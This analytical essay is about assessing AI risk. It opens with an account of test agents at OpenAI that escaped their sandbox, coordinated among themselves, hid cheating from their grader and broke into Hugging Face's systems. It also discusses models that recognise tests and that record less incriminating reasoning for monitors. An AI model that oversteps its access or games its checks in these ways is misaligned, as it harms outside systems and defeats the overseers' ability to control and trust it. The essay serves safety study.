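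OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before this. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents accessing the internet when they were not allowed to. Responders traced a monitoring alert from 27 June to agents on ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage of the internal service. Staff took the service offline and repaired it, but the leaders handling the incident did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access by a different route.

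OpenAI's description of the danger changed over the following weeks. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models that were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal inside a "highly isolated" environment, and concluded that safety and security have to keep pace with what models can do. In August the company called the event a "warning shot" and wrote about loss of control. The technical report concluded that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, and it compared the agents' conduct to coordinated attacks by "traditional threat actors". But it also called the incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages between agents. The report treats the agents much like an enemy in its security chapter and as a badly trained product in its alignment chapter.

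### How each camp reads it

The missed warnings support commentators who stress human responsibility. Parmy Olson's column *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) accepts that the danger is real but insists that the failures were human. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) argues that self-serving hype about AI going rogue steers regulators towards the wrong remedies. Hugging Face made mistakes too. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that the platform's own tools recognised the attack but did not flag it prominently enough to alert a person in time. It quotes a security specialist who called the episode more a failure of defence than exceptionally good offence.

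All this explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they targeted Hugging Face, which no employee had chosen. The failure to stop them doesn't change the fact that the agents carried out the intrusion. The intrusion is also hard to reconcile with the mirage camp's low opinion of what AI can do, because the agents found previously unknown flaws in working commercial systems and combined them without help.

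The strongest evidence for the normal-technology reading is a measurement OpenAI made afterwards. It tested how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. With a reduction of that size, a model that compromised infrastructure in 100 of 10,000 test runs would be expected to do so at most once in 10,000 runs with the product's protections. Because the same model can produce such different rates, a figure for "the threat from the model" means little without a description of how a company is using it.

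Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, makes a related point in Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*. He said OpenAI relied on a single assessment at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as the system gains new abilities. Each such change should prompt a reassessment of what the model can do and whether the task should continue. On that view, the warnings of May and June should have prompted reassessment, but the people who saw them had no procedure for it.

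For the autonomous-power camp, the important finding is that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is close to what the argument about instrumental goals predicts. Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research called the attack a "major warning shot".

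Two months before the intrusion, the Federation of American Scientists noted that earlier demonstrations of such behaviour were contested because they took place in artificial settings, often with prompts that invited it. That criticism partly applies here, since OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and had removed safeguards. But the target it gave them was test software, and Hugging Face's servers were real and outside the test. The case therefore supports the claim that agents may do things nobody intended. It gives much less support to the idea that they form final goals of their own, since people had set the score they were pursuing.

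Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. OpenAI had paused another unreleased model after it got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. The behaviour is therefore not peculiar to one company, but an assessor cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many runs produced those incidents.

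### One intrusion, two boundaries

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible or which model they ran on. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an "attacker" that got in through weaknesses in the company's systems and took credentials. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, replaced the credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. This account matches the security definition of risk almost word for word, with a threat, a vulnerability and a harmful result. The match did not depend on a motive, since Hugging Face had to make the same repairs whether the source was a criminal, a government or a test that had gone wrong.

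OpenAI was in a different position, because the source of the harm was inside its own system boundary and nobody there had intended it. An assessor who followed NIST's advice on adversaries would have asked about intent and choice of targets, but there was no adversary to assess. Hazard language works better. In Leveson and Thomas's method, the hazard would be that an agent under test can send commands to computers outside the test. This was already true by 26 May, more than six weeks before the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. An assessor would not have had to guess which company the agents might reach, or why.

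Treating the system itself as a hazard might have made the warnings harder to set aside. Odd network traffic that turns out to come from a hacking test looks explained to someone watching for attackers, but someone watching for hazards would see it as a reason to stop the test until the hazard has been removed.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that OpenAI and Hugging Face described one intrusion "from opposite ends", and that there was no external adversary. This is true for OpenAI, but to Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were as external as any intruder. The agents also attacked OpenAI's internal servers, so a system can be an outsider even to parts of the company that runs it.

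| Where the assessor draws the boundary | Where the agents are | The term that fits | What the assessor's side can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around Hugging Face | Outside | Threat | Its own weaknesses and alarms, but not the agents |
| Around the whole of OpenAI | Inside | Hazard | The test, the agents' isolation and their training |
| Around OpenAI's internal servers only | Outside | Threat | Access to the servers; another team runs the test |

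As with the file server, the choice of term depends on where the boundary is, at least for people who use "threat" in its narrow sense. In NIST's broad sense, the agents are a threat source in all three rows. Security engineers also call a dishonest employee an insider threat, so being inside the boundary doesn't by itself rule out the word. Unlike that case, the case of OpenAI's agents involved no person who meant harm.

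The boundary does not, however, determine how the source of harm will respond when somebody tries to stop it, and that response matters more for the assessment than the label does. After the Tempe crash, Uber repaired its test car's software for tracking pedestrians, and no one had to worry that the car would look for a way around the repair. OpenAI repaired its internal service, and within a day of the tests resuming the agents had found another way out. An assessor who classed the agents as a hazard and then treated them like a worn valve, with a fixed rate of failure, would have concluded that the repair had ended the problem. OpenAI needed the hazard definition to see that it was responsible for removing the danger, but it also needed to ask, as a security engineer would, what the agents would do next.

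### Goals without motives

That habit carries its own danger, according to Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling consultant. In *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, on Shostack + Friends Blog, he objects that human-like descriptions of the agents misled people trying to analyse them. One news report had said that an agent left notes "apparently for future versions of itself". Shostack questions that assumption. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the notes could as easily have been reminders to keep it on track during a long task. He also rejects the popular claim that the model escaped, because it stayed on OpenAI's servers and ran commands elsewhere.

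These objections are practical, because an investigator who believes that a model escaped will search for a copy of it on somebody else's computers instead of examining the connections that let its commands through. Shostack includes anthropomorphisation (attributing human qualities to things) in Shostack + Friends Blog's list of eight things that go wrong with systems built on language models.

OpenAI's later findings only partly support him. Agents did often begin by leaving a note as a kind of external memory. But in the first entry on what became their shared message board, on 12 May, an agent asked any other agent that had a certain missing file to upload it. The more human-sounding description, that the agents were communicating, was accurate here. An analyst who read every note as a private reminder would have missed the cooperation that OpenAI's controls had not allowed for.

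The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a broader defence of describing the agents in human terms. He had written about them as a civilisation with conspiracies and sacrifices. When critics complained, he replied that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention and collaboration when behaviour is hard to understand without it. Olson thinks such language draws attention away from what OpenAI failed to do, and remarks that a scientist could describe a viral infection in the same dramatic style.

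Her comparison also suggests a way out of the dispute, because people routinely assess viruses as threats. A Federation of American Scientists report gives polio as an example of a high threat that vaccination reduced, but it also defines threat as intent multiplied by capability, which would give polio a threat of zero because a virus has no intent. An assessor can avoid this contradiction by using evidence in place of intent, as NIST's guide does for accidents. For an AI system, that would be evidence of a tendency, meaning how often the system takes a harmful course under stated conditions. OpenAI measured one such tendency, how often a model compromises infrastructure.

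Describing a system's tendencies is still not quite enough if the system pursues a goal. The Next Web repeats a comparison from the technology site TechCrunch, in which the agent is like a bear that tries every cooler on a campsite and needs only one to open. Campers don't have to think the bear is malicious, but they do need to know that it is after food and will move on to the next cooler. They don't need to know anything like this about a flood. An assessor can similarly describe an agent by the result it keeps working towards and how it changes its methods when something blocks it, without deciding whether it has anything that should be called intention.

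This description can be tested against the agents' behaviour. An intruder who meant harm would probably have moved quietly, but the agents carried out about 17,600 actions in four and a half days with no attempt at stealth, and they ran destructive commands only in a trial mode that changes nothing. They did sometimes try to hide their cheating from the system that marked their work. A machine with a random fault would not have hidden only from the marking system, but a system that pursues a score would, because only the marking system could affect the score.

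If an assessor had written "seeks a higher score" in May, the description would still have been incomplete. The assessor would not have predicted that some agents would give up their own tasks to help the group, as the autonomous-power camp stresses, or that others would read the message board and decline to take part, and a few would take steps to stop the transfer of private data.

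## Whether behaviour nobody has listed can be given a probability

No description of OpenAI's agents written in May would have been complete, and a sensible assessor would have known that. Kaplan and Garrick's residual scenario would have covered the behaviour left out, but it helps only if assessors can give unlisted behaviour a probability that is better than a guess. Much of the disagreement among the four views is about whether they can.

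Statisticians can use test records to estimate the probability of behaviour nobody has listed. How much the estimate helps depends on why the behaviour is missing from the records. Assessors may be able to name a behaviour they have never seen, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a poison gas, or they may never have thought of it.

### A clean record

Suppose a tester runs an agent *n* times and sees no harm. The naive estimate of the chance of harm is zero, which is too optimistic, because a rare harm could easily have stayed hidden. If the true chance of harm on each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can then find the value of *p* at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

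(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes 10,000 runs without causing harm, the statisticians' rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of harm at 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million runs. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The limit means only that, if the rate were higher, a record with no harm would turn up less than one time in twenty.

Suppose the company runs its 300 trials on the file server and the agent never deletes a record that somebody needs. The upper limit on the rate of such deletions is then one in 100 clean-ups. With about 18 clean-ups a year and a loss of $400,000 per deletion, the expected loss could still be as high as about $73,000 a year, the same as the earlier estimate. The company would need about 550 trials without such a deletion to bring that figure below the $40,000 it expects to lose to attackers. One deletion during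 the trials would raise the upper limit on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials.

The rule does not require a list of harms. If the agent deleted the contracts, the record would no longer be clean, even if nobody had thought of the contracts. The limit therefore covers listed and unlisted harm together, which partly answers critics who say that any figure for the residual scenario is invented. But to support the 0.02 a year that the assessor allowed for that scenario, the company would need about 2,700 clean trials, costing about $46,000. Those trials would also cover only what the agent does while clearing the disk, whereas the residual scenario covers everything it does.

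### Kinds of behaviour seen once

A tester can also use the unexpected behaviours already observed to estimate the chance of a new one. While breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, Turing worked out how to estimate the chance of meeting something that had not appeared in his sample. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

The tester sorts the behaviour in *n* runs into kinds and counts how many kinds appeared exactly once. If that number is *N*₁, the chance that the next run shows a kind nobody has seen before is about *N*₁/*n*. If the tester removes one of the *n* records at random, the chance that its kind is missing from the other *n* − 1 is *N*₁/*n*, because only a kind that appeared once would be missing. This is almost the same as the chance that the next run shows a kind missing from all *n* records. If 12 kinds appeared once in 10,000 runs, the estimate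 is 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent. Over the next 10,000 runs the tester should expect at most about 12 new kinds, and probably fewer, because the chance of seeing a new kind falls as more kinds are found.

This method comes closer than the rule of three to giving unlisted behaviour a probability of its own. Suppose that in the company's 300 trials the agent did three odd things once each, renaming a folder, compressing a file twice and emailing the manager. Three in 300 gives an estimated 1 per cent chance of new behaviour per clean-up, or about 0.18 occurrences a year. That is nine times the 0.02 in the residual row, but most new behaviour would do no harm, and the method doesn't estimate how much would. Counting only harmful one-offs doesn't help, because there were none and the estimate would be zero. The tester would be better off with the rule of three.

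The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of behaviour. Suppose the 12 one-offs were deletions of 12 different folders. Counting each as a separate kind gives a 0.12 per cent chance of something new, while counting them all as "deletes a folder" gives one kind, seen 12 times, and an estimate of zero. The courts face a similar choice when they decide how precisely somebody had to foresee an injury. A tester should at least fix the categories before looking at the records, since otherwise it is easy to lump the surprises together until the estimate looks acceptably low.

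### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

Even runs in which nothing went wrong contain information, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same question can get 999 refusals and one dangerous answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it complied harmfully with 1.6 per cent of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. The rate for Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

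A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast failures not yet seen in testing. They reasoned that most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few worst queries, and that the worst query in a million will be worse than the worst in a thousand. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a fairly regular way as the number of queries rises.

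The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fitted a line through the ten highest scores in a test and extended it.

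As a simplified example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.001. Then −ln *p* is 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75. If this pattern continues, −ln *p* is 5.18 for one query in 10,000 and 3.89 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.006 and 0.02. The developer should expect at least one of 100,000 queries from users to have about a one-in-fifty chance of getting the dangerous answer, compared with one in a thousand for the worst query in the test.

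To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances, all trying to extract instructions for making them. They took sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, a factor of about 250, for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, so a minority must have missed very widely. They were too low, which would wrongly reassure a developer, in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

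Those figures are for the probability of one particular dangerous sentence, which is quick to calculate but not quite what developers worry about. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. The average error was only about a factor of 1.5. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, under 100,000 different sets of instructions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but choosing such an answer is very different from acting that way.

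Sampling each query thousands of times takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by altering a model's internal activity so that harmful answers became common. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten and the original one time in 10,000, each harmful answer counts as a thousandth. Fifty of them in 500 samples then give 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. A tester who took 500 samples from the original model would see no harmful answers 95 per cent of the time. In the researchers' tests, the method gave the same estimates as sampling the original model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

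Both methods require somebody to name the behaviour first. Jones and colleagues could forecast poison-gas instructions because they knew what such instructions look like. Their method is an advance because it can give a probability to a named behaviour that nobody has seen, but it cannot do this for a danger that nobody has imagined.

### Forecasting from real conversations

A developer can try to reproduce all of a model's future use and look at what goes wrong, instead of writing tests for particular dangers. Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll of OpenAI described an early version of this method in December 2025 and called it production evaluations. OpenAI tried it on a release in March 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

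OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model from users who allow such use, with identifying details removed. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate automated audit looks for kinds that are not on the list. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which OpenAI checks after release by grading real conversations in the same way. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four models.

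The table compares forecast rates for GPT-5.4 with the observed rates, per 100,000 replies. The first column of figures gives the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2, which a developer would predict for GPT-5.4 by assuming that nothing changes.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
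| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Produces hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encourages emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presents as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The forecast caught the threefold rise in false claims about tools, which a developer who assumed no change would have missed. However, the browser trick became about 21 times more common than forecast.

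The simulation did better than OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that have made models misbehave before. For banned content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests in 7 of 13. The simulation did less well against the assumption that nothing changes. Its predictions were closer to the actual rate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score across all 20, on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, was no better. It was closer on eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about.

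The table uses forecasts that Williams and colleagues registered on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They had registered earlier forecasts on 6 March, ahead of the release, and then improved the simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at release, estimated that 99.9534 per cent of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The improved simulation forecast 36.5 and the later count was 63.4, so the system card's estimate was closer on this item.

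The browser trick is also the only real evidence that the method can find unlisted behaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, when nobody was tracking it. The researchers later audited a simulated release of that model and found that the audit would have caught it. This is encouraging, but it is a single case of a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew was there.

For GPT-5.4 they also calculated an upper limit on how often unlisted misaligned behaviour occurs, using about 700,000 real conversations after release. They assumed that their audit would always notice a new kind of misaligned behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. A kind that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times in the sample, with about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such kinds, the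 chance of missing at least one would be at most 5 per cent. The audit found nothing new, so if the assumptions hold, any remaining new kind probably occurs in fewer than 2.86 of every 100,000 replies.

This is a more cautious version of the rule of three, which would give a limit of about 0.43 per 100,000 from the same sample. The limit here is nearly seven times higher because it allows for the possibility that an auditor may overlook something that occurs only once or twice. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below the higher limit would occur almost 29,000 times a day.

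Replaying conversations is harder for agents, since an unreleased agent that acts on real systems could do the damage the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the replies of the agent's tools, and gave it a copy of the original code and records of past tool replies. The researchers then asked a separate model to tell real records from simulated ones. Simulated records passed as real 49.5 per cent of the time when the imitator had this material, about the rate expected by chance, and 11.6 per cent of the time when it did not.

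Outside assessors do not have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. So an outsider could get a rough forecast for ordinary chat.

### Estimating harm while the system runs

A forecast made at release goes out of date as people find new uses for a system. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a model that would keep estimating risk for as long as the system runs. They define risk as expected harm:

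*R* = ∫ *L*(ω) *p*(ω) dω

Here ω is a possible outcome, *L*(ω) is the harm it does and *p*(ω) is its probability. When there are only a few outcomes, this is a sum like the one for the file server, where the products in the table added up to $165,000 a year.

CENTRY cannot observe any of these quantities, so it predicts how the AI system and its surroundings will interact, measures how far the real interaction differs, and treats a large difference as evidence about hidden sources of risk. It groups these sources into the system's data, hardware and models, and keeps revising a rating for each. Banerjee and Raju call this three-part division a working allocation, and do not claim that behaviour alone could show how much each part contributes.

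Surprise is a poor stand-in for harm, although it can be measured without listing behaviours in advance. On the file server, the agent regularly deletes folders that nobody has opened for a year, so deleting the payroll would look routine. If the agent instead stopped to ask the manager for advice, that would be unusual but harmless. The model can use records that link past behaviour to its causes, but no such records exist for a kind of harm that has never happened. The estimate then depends heavily on the initial ratings, which come from people's judgement of the data, hardware and models.

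The support for CENTRY is so far mostly mathematical. Banerjee and Raju prove results about false alarms, detection delays and staying within a set limit on risk, each under stated assumptions, and they work through an illustrative example. The contributions they list do not include a trial on a deployed system. OpenAI's forecasts, by contrast, have been compared with actual outcomes, and some were wrong.

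### Very low failure rates

For the worst harms, an assessor needs to show that the probability is tiny, which is hard to do by testing. The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained why in their 1993 paper *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. The usual target for the most critical systems on a passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and by the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target would take three times as much testing without a single failure.

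They also asked how to predict future reliability from a clean record. If an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of a further *s* clean hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is a half when *s* equals *t*. On this reasoning, a company whose agent has run without trouble for a month has even odds of another such month. Most managers would be more confident than that, and they may be right, but their extra confidence comes almost entirely from what they believed about the agent beforehand.

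AI developers can test faster than aircraft makers because they can run many copies at once, but they also deploy many copies at once. To show that a harm should occur less than once over a period of use, a tester needs about three times as many runs without that harm as there will be uses in that period. For a billion messages a day over ten years, that is about 11 trillion runs. OpenAI says that its simulation cannot measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

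Jones and colleagues hoped to get past this obstacle by extending their line. They would not have to extend it much further to reach a billion queries, but they checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Beyond that, a forecaster has to trust that the pattern continues, and an assessor who worries about catastrophes most needs the forecast in this unchecked range.

A clean record also becomes less relevant when a new model replaces the old one. The GPT-5.1 conversations in OpenAI's study come from four weeks in late 2025, and those from its successor begin two days later. Some of what a developer learns about one model probably applies to the next, but false claims about tools rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the developer cannot simply continue the count across models.

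### Use that differs from the tests

All of these calculations assume that future use will resemble the tests. This assumption is safe for dice but often doubtful for an AI system.

Suppose that a share *w* of real use happens under conditions that the tests never included. The tests put a limit of about 3/*n* on harm under the conditions they covered, and no limit at all on the rest, so the most an assessor can say about the total is:

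rate of harm ≤ (1 − *w*) × 3/*n* + *w*

If one use in a thousand is of an untested kind, the upper limit after 10,000 clean runs is about 1.3 harms per thousand uses. After a million clean runs it is still about 1.0 per thousand. Beyond a certain point, more testing of the same kind barely lowers the limit, which depends on *w*, the share of uses that are of an untested kind, and the tests cannot measure *w*. For example, extra coding tests would probably not have revealed emergent misalignment.

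Small changes in conditions can matter too. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the model, and found that the probability of a harmful answer could change by several orders of magnitude. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models, which are also changes in conditions.

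An agent can also change the conditions it operates in. Once the agents on ExploitGym began exchanging messages, records of how agents behaved alone no longer matched the conditions on ExploitGym.

OpenAI's simulation handles this problem better than invented tests do because it draws on what people really asked, although they were asking an older model. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence about a model with new abilities or tools, which people may use in ways not found in past conversations. In their data, however, most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service rather than from changes in what people asked. They calculate that if the simulation had matched the service perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for forecasts from one model to a similar one, but the data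 cover no other kind.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is an unusual condition, and current models can often recognise one. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of records from conventional tests as tests, and 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The cues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

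If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, clean runs are much weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 10,000 clean runs, only about 100 show how it acts when it thinks the work is real, and the upper limit on the probability of bad behaviour rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. This is a pessimistic case. GPT-5.2 identified the tests when asked, but a model that can spot a test may never consider whether it is in one while working, or may do so and act no differently. However, OpenAI accepts that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

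Replaying real conversations removes most of the cues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as for real ones. This is probably the strongest argument for the method, since running an ordinary test more times would not remove those cues. The method does not help with rare and extreme situations, which testers have to invent because no past conversation contains them. An agent may well suspect a test in such situations, for example if it finds an exposed administrator's password on a test server.

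Testers of OpenAI's next generation of models met this problem in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test, based on the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the company put bait in the systems around its hardest hacking tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the bait in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says this does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in other settings. The news publication Transformer reports that Astra also wrote about being tested much more often than Sol did, and that Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this made its own tests somewhat useless. The drop in attacks is too large to ignore, and OpenAI says it did not train Astra on imitations of this test. But an assessor cannot use the drop to give a probability for Astra's behaviour outside the test without first deciding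 how much of it comes from better behaviour and how much from Astra being better at recognising tests.

### Harm that nobody would recognise

The numbers in this section are frequencies of things a grader can identify, under conditions like those of the sample. To apply the rule of three, someone has to judge that each run was clean. The Good–Turing estimate requires someone to sort behaviour into kinds, and OpenAI's forecasts rely on a model to read the replies and spot what is wrong with them.

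For some kinds of deception, OpenAI's graders rely on the new model's written reasoning. For example, a model that gives a false answer may have admitted in its reasoning that it was guessing. If later models write less of this down, the measured rate of deception will fall even if they deceive people just as often. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It also reports that Astra got about 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The graders found that misbehaviour by reading the reasoning, so the simulation alone can't show whether Astra misbehaved less or wrote down less of the evidence. Astra also did better on other tests, some of which judged what it did, so much of the improvement is probably real.

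Some harm does not appear in any single run. OpenAI's simulation regenerates one reply at a time, so it can catch a reply that encourages a lonely user to depend on the chatbot, but not the effect of a year of slightly flattering replies. Harm from an agent's work may also appear long after the test. If an agent deletes a payroll archive and nobody on the test team knows that an auditor will ask for it next spring, the team will record the deletion as a successful clean-up. Each such deletion counts as a clean run, which lowers the upper limit the company reports on the probability of harm.

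## Whether harm can be limited without predicting behaviour

People may be able to limit the harm from behaviour that nobody listed in advance, even if they cannot reliably estimate its probability. The four views differ on this. Safety engineers have reason to be optimistic, because a rule that stops any command from deleting the only copy of a needed record works no matter who gives the command. People who count ignorance as part of risk have reason to doubt this, because whoever writes such a rule may not understand the system it has to restrain. A well-known argument on their side is that nobody can predict the actions of a system more capable than themselves.

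### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents this argument as a four-step proof. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals.

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
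2. The person could then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predicted the system would do.
3. That would make the person as smart as the system.
4. By definition nobody is, so the supposition is false.

The third step holds only for someone who predicts unaided. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia largely about AI, objected that anyone could work through a chess program's calculations on paper and learn its next move. The entry allows for this by limiting its claim to prediction without a machine's help. A company that runs its agent on a copied server has that help, and it learns what the agent does without becoming any smarter.

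The proof also shows only that a person will get some of the system's decisions wrong, because the supposition it refutes covers all of them. A weak chess player can predict a grandmaster's move when only one is legal, and can often guess an obvious recapture. Assessors rarely need to predict the exact action, only whether it will fall into some harmful class, such as deleting a record that somebody needs. Yampolskiy concedes that people can still make better-than-chance statistical predictions, and he repeated both the proof and the concession in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

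Yampolskiy's argument therefore establishes only that nobody can always predict, unaided, exactly what a more capable system will do. He goes much further and concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. That conclusion also requires that people cannot make a system safe without predicting its actions, which he does not prove. Nobody can predict the moves of the best chess programs, but a program that can only print moves on a screen does no harm.

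He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. But the theorem does not rule out proving things about a single program that engineers have deliberately kept simple.

He thinks that most of the countless ways to reach any goal have harmful side effects, which is a more troubling claim for an assessor. The file-server agent, for example, pursued a harmless goal in a harmful way.

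### Predicting the result without the moves

The standard reply comes from *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagined the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would have guessed the same next move for either man, but he could still predict that Kasparov would win.

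He compared this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. A reader added that a thermostat set to 20°C allows the same kind of prediction, because the owner knows what the temperature will be but not when the heating will come on. Such predictions are therefore possible for any system that corrects its course towards a target, however simple.

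Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write convincingly about a character more intelligent than himself. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov. Suppose an onlooker assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and an imaginary player called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The onlooker's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but anyone would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue probably means the computer has found something the onlooker missed.

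A list of probabilities for single actions may leave out the most useful fact about a capable agent, which is the outcome its actions lead to. But this reply only lets an assessor predict that the agent will reach its goal. On the file server, everyone could predict that the disk would stay below 80 per cent full, and the company still lost its payroll archive. Yudkowsky's passenger likewise knows that he will reach the airport, but not whether his friend will run a red light on the way. The reply refutes the claim that people can know nothing about a more capable system, but it helps little when the harm comes from how the system reaches its goal.

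Researchers at MIRI have tried to formalise this kind of trust mathematically, mainly for an AI system that designs a successor smarter than itself. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that such a system has to reason about its successor abstractly, because if it could predict the successor in detail, it would already be as smart.

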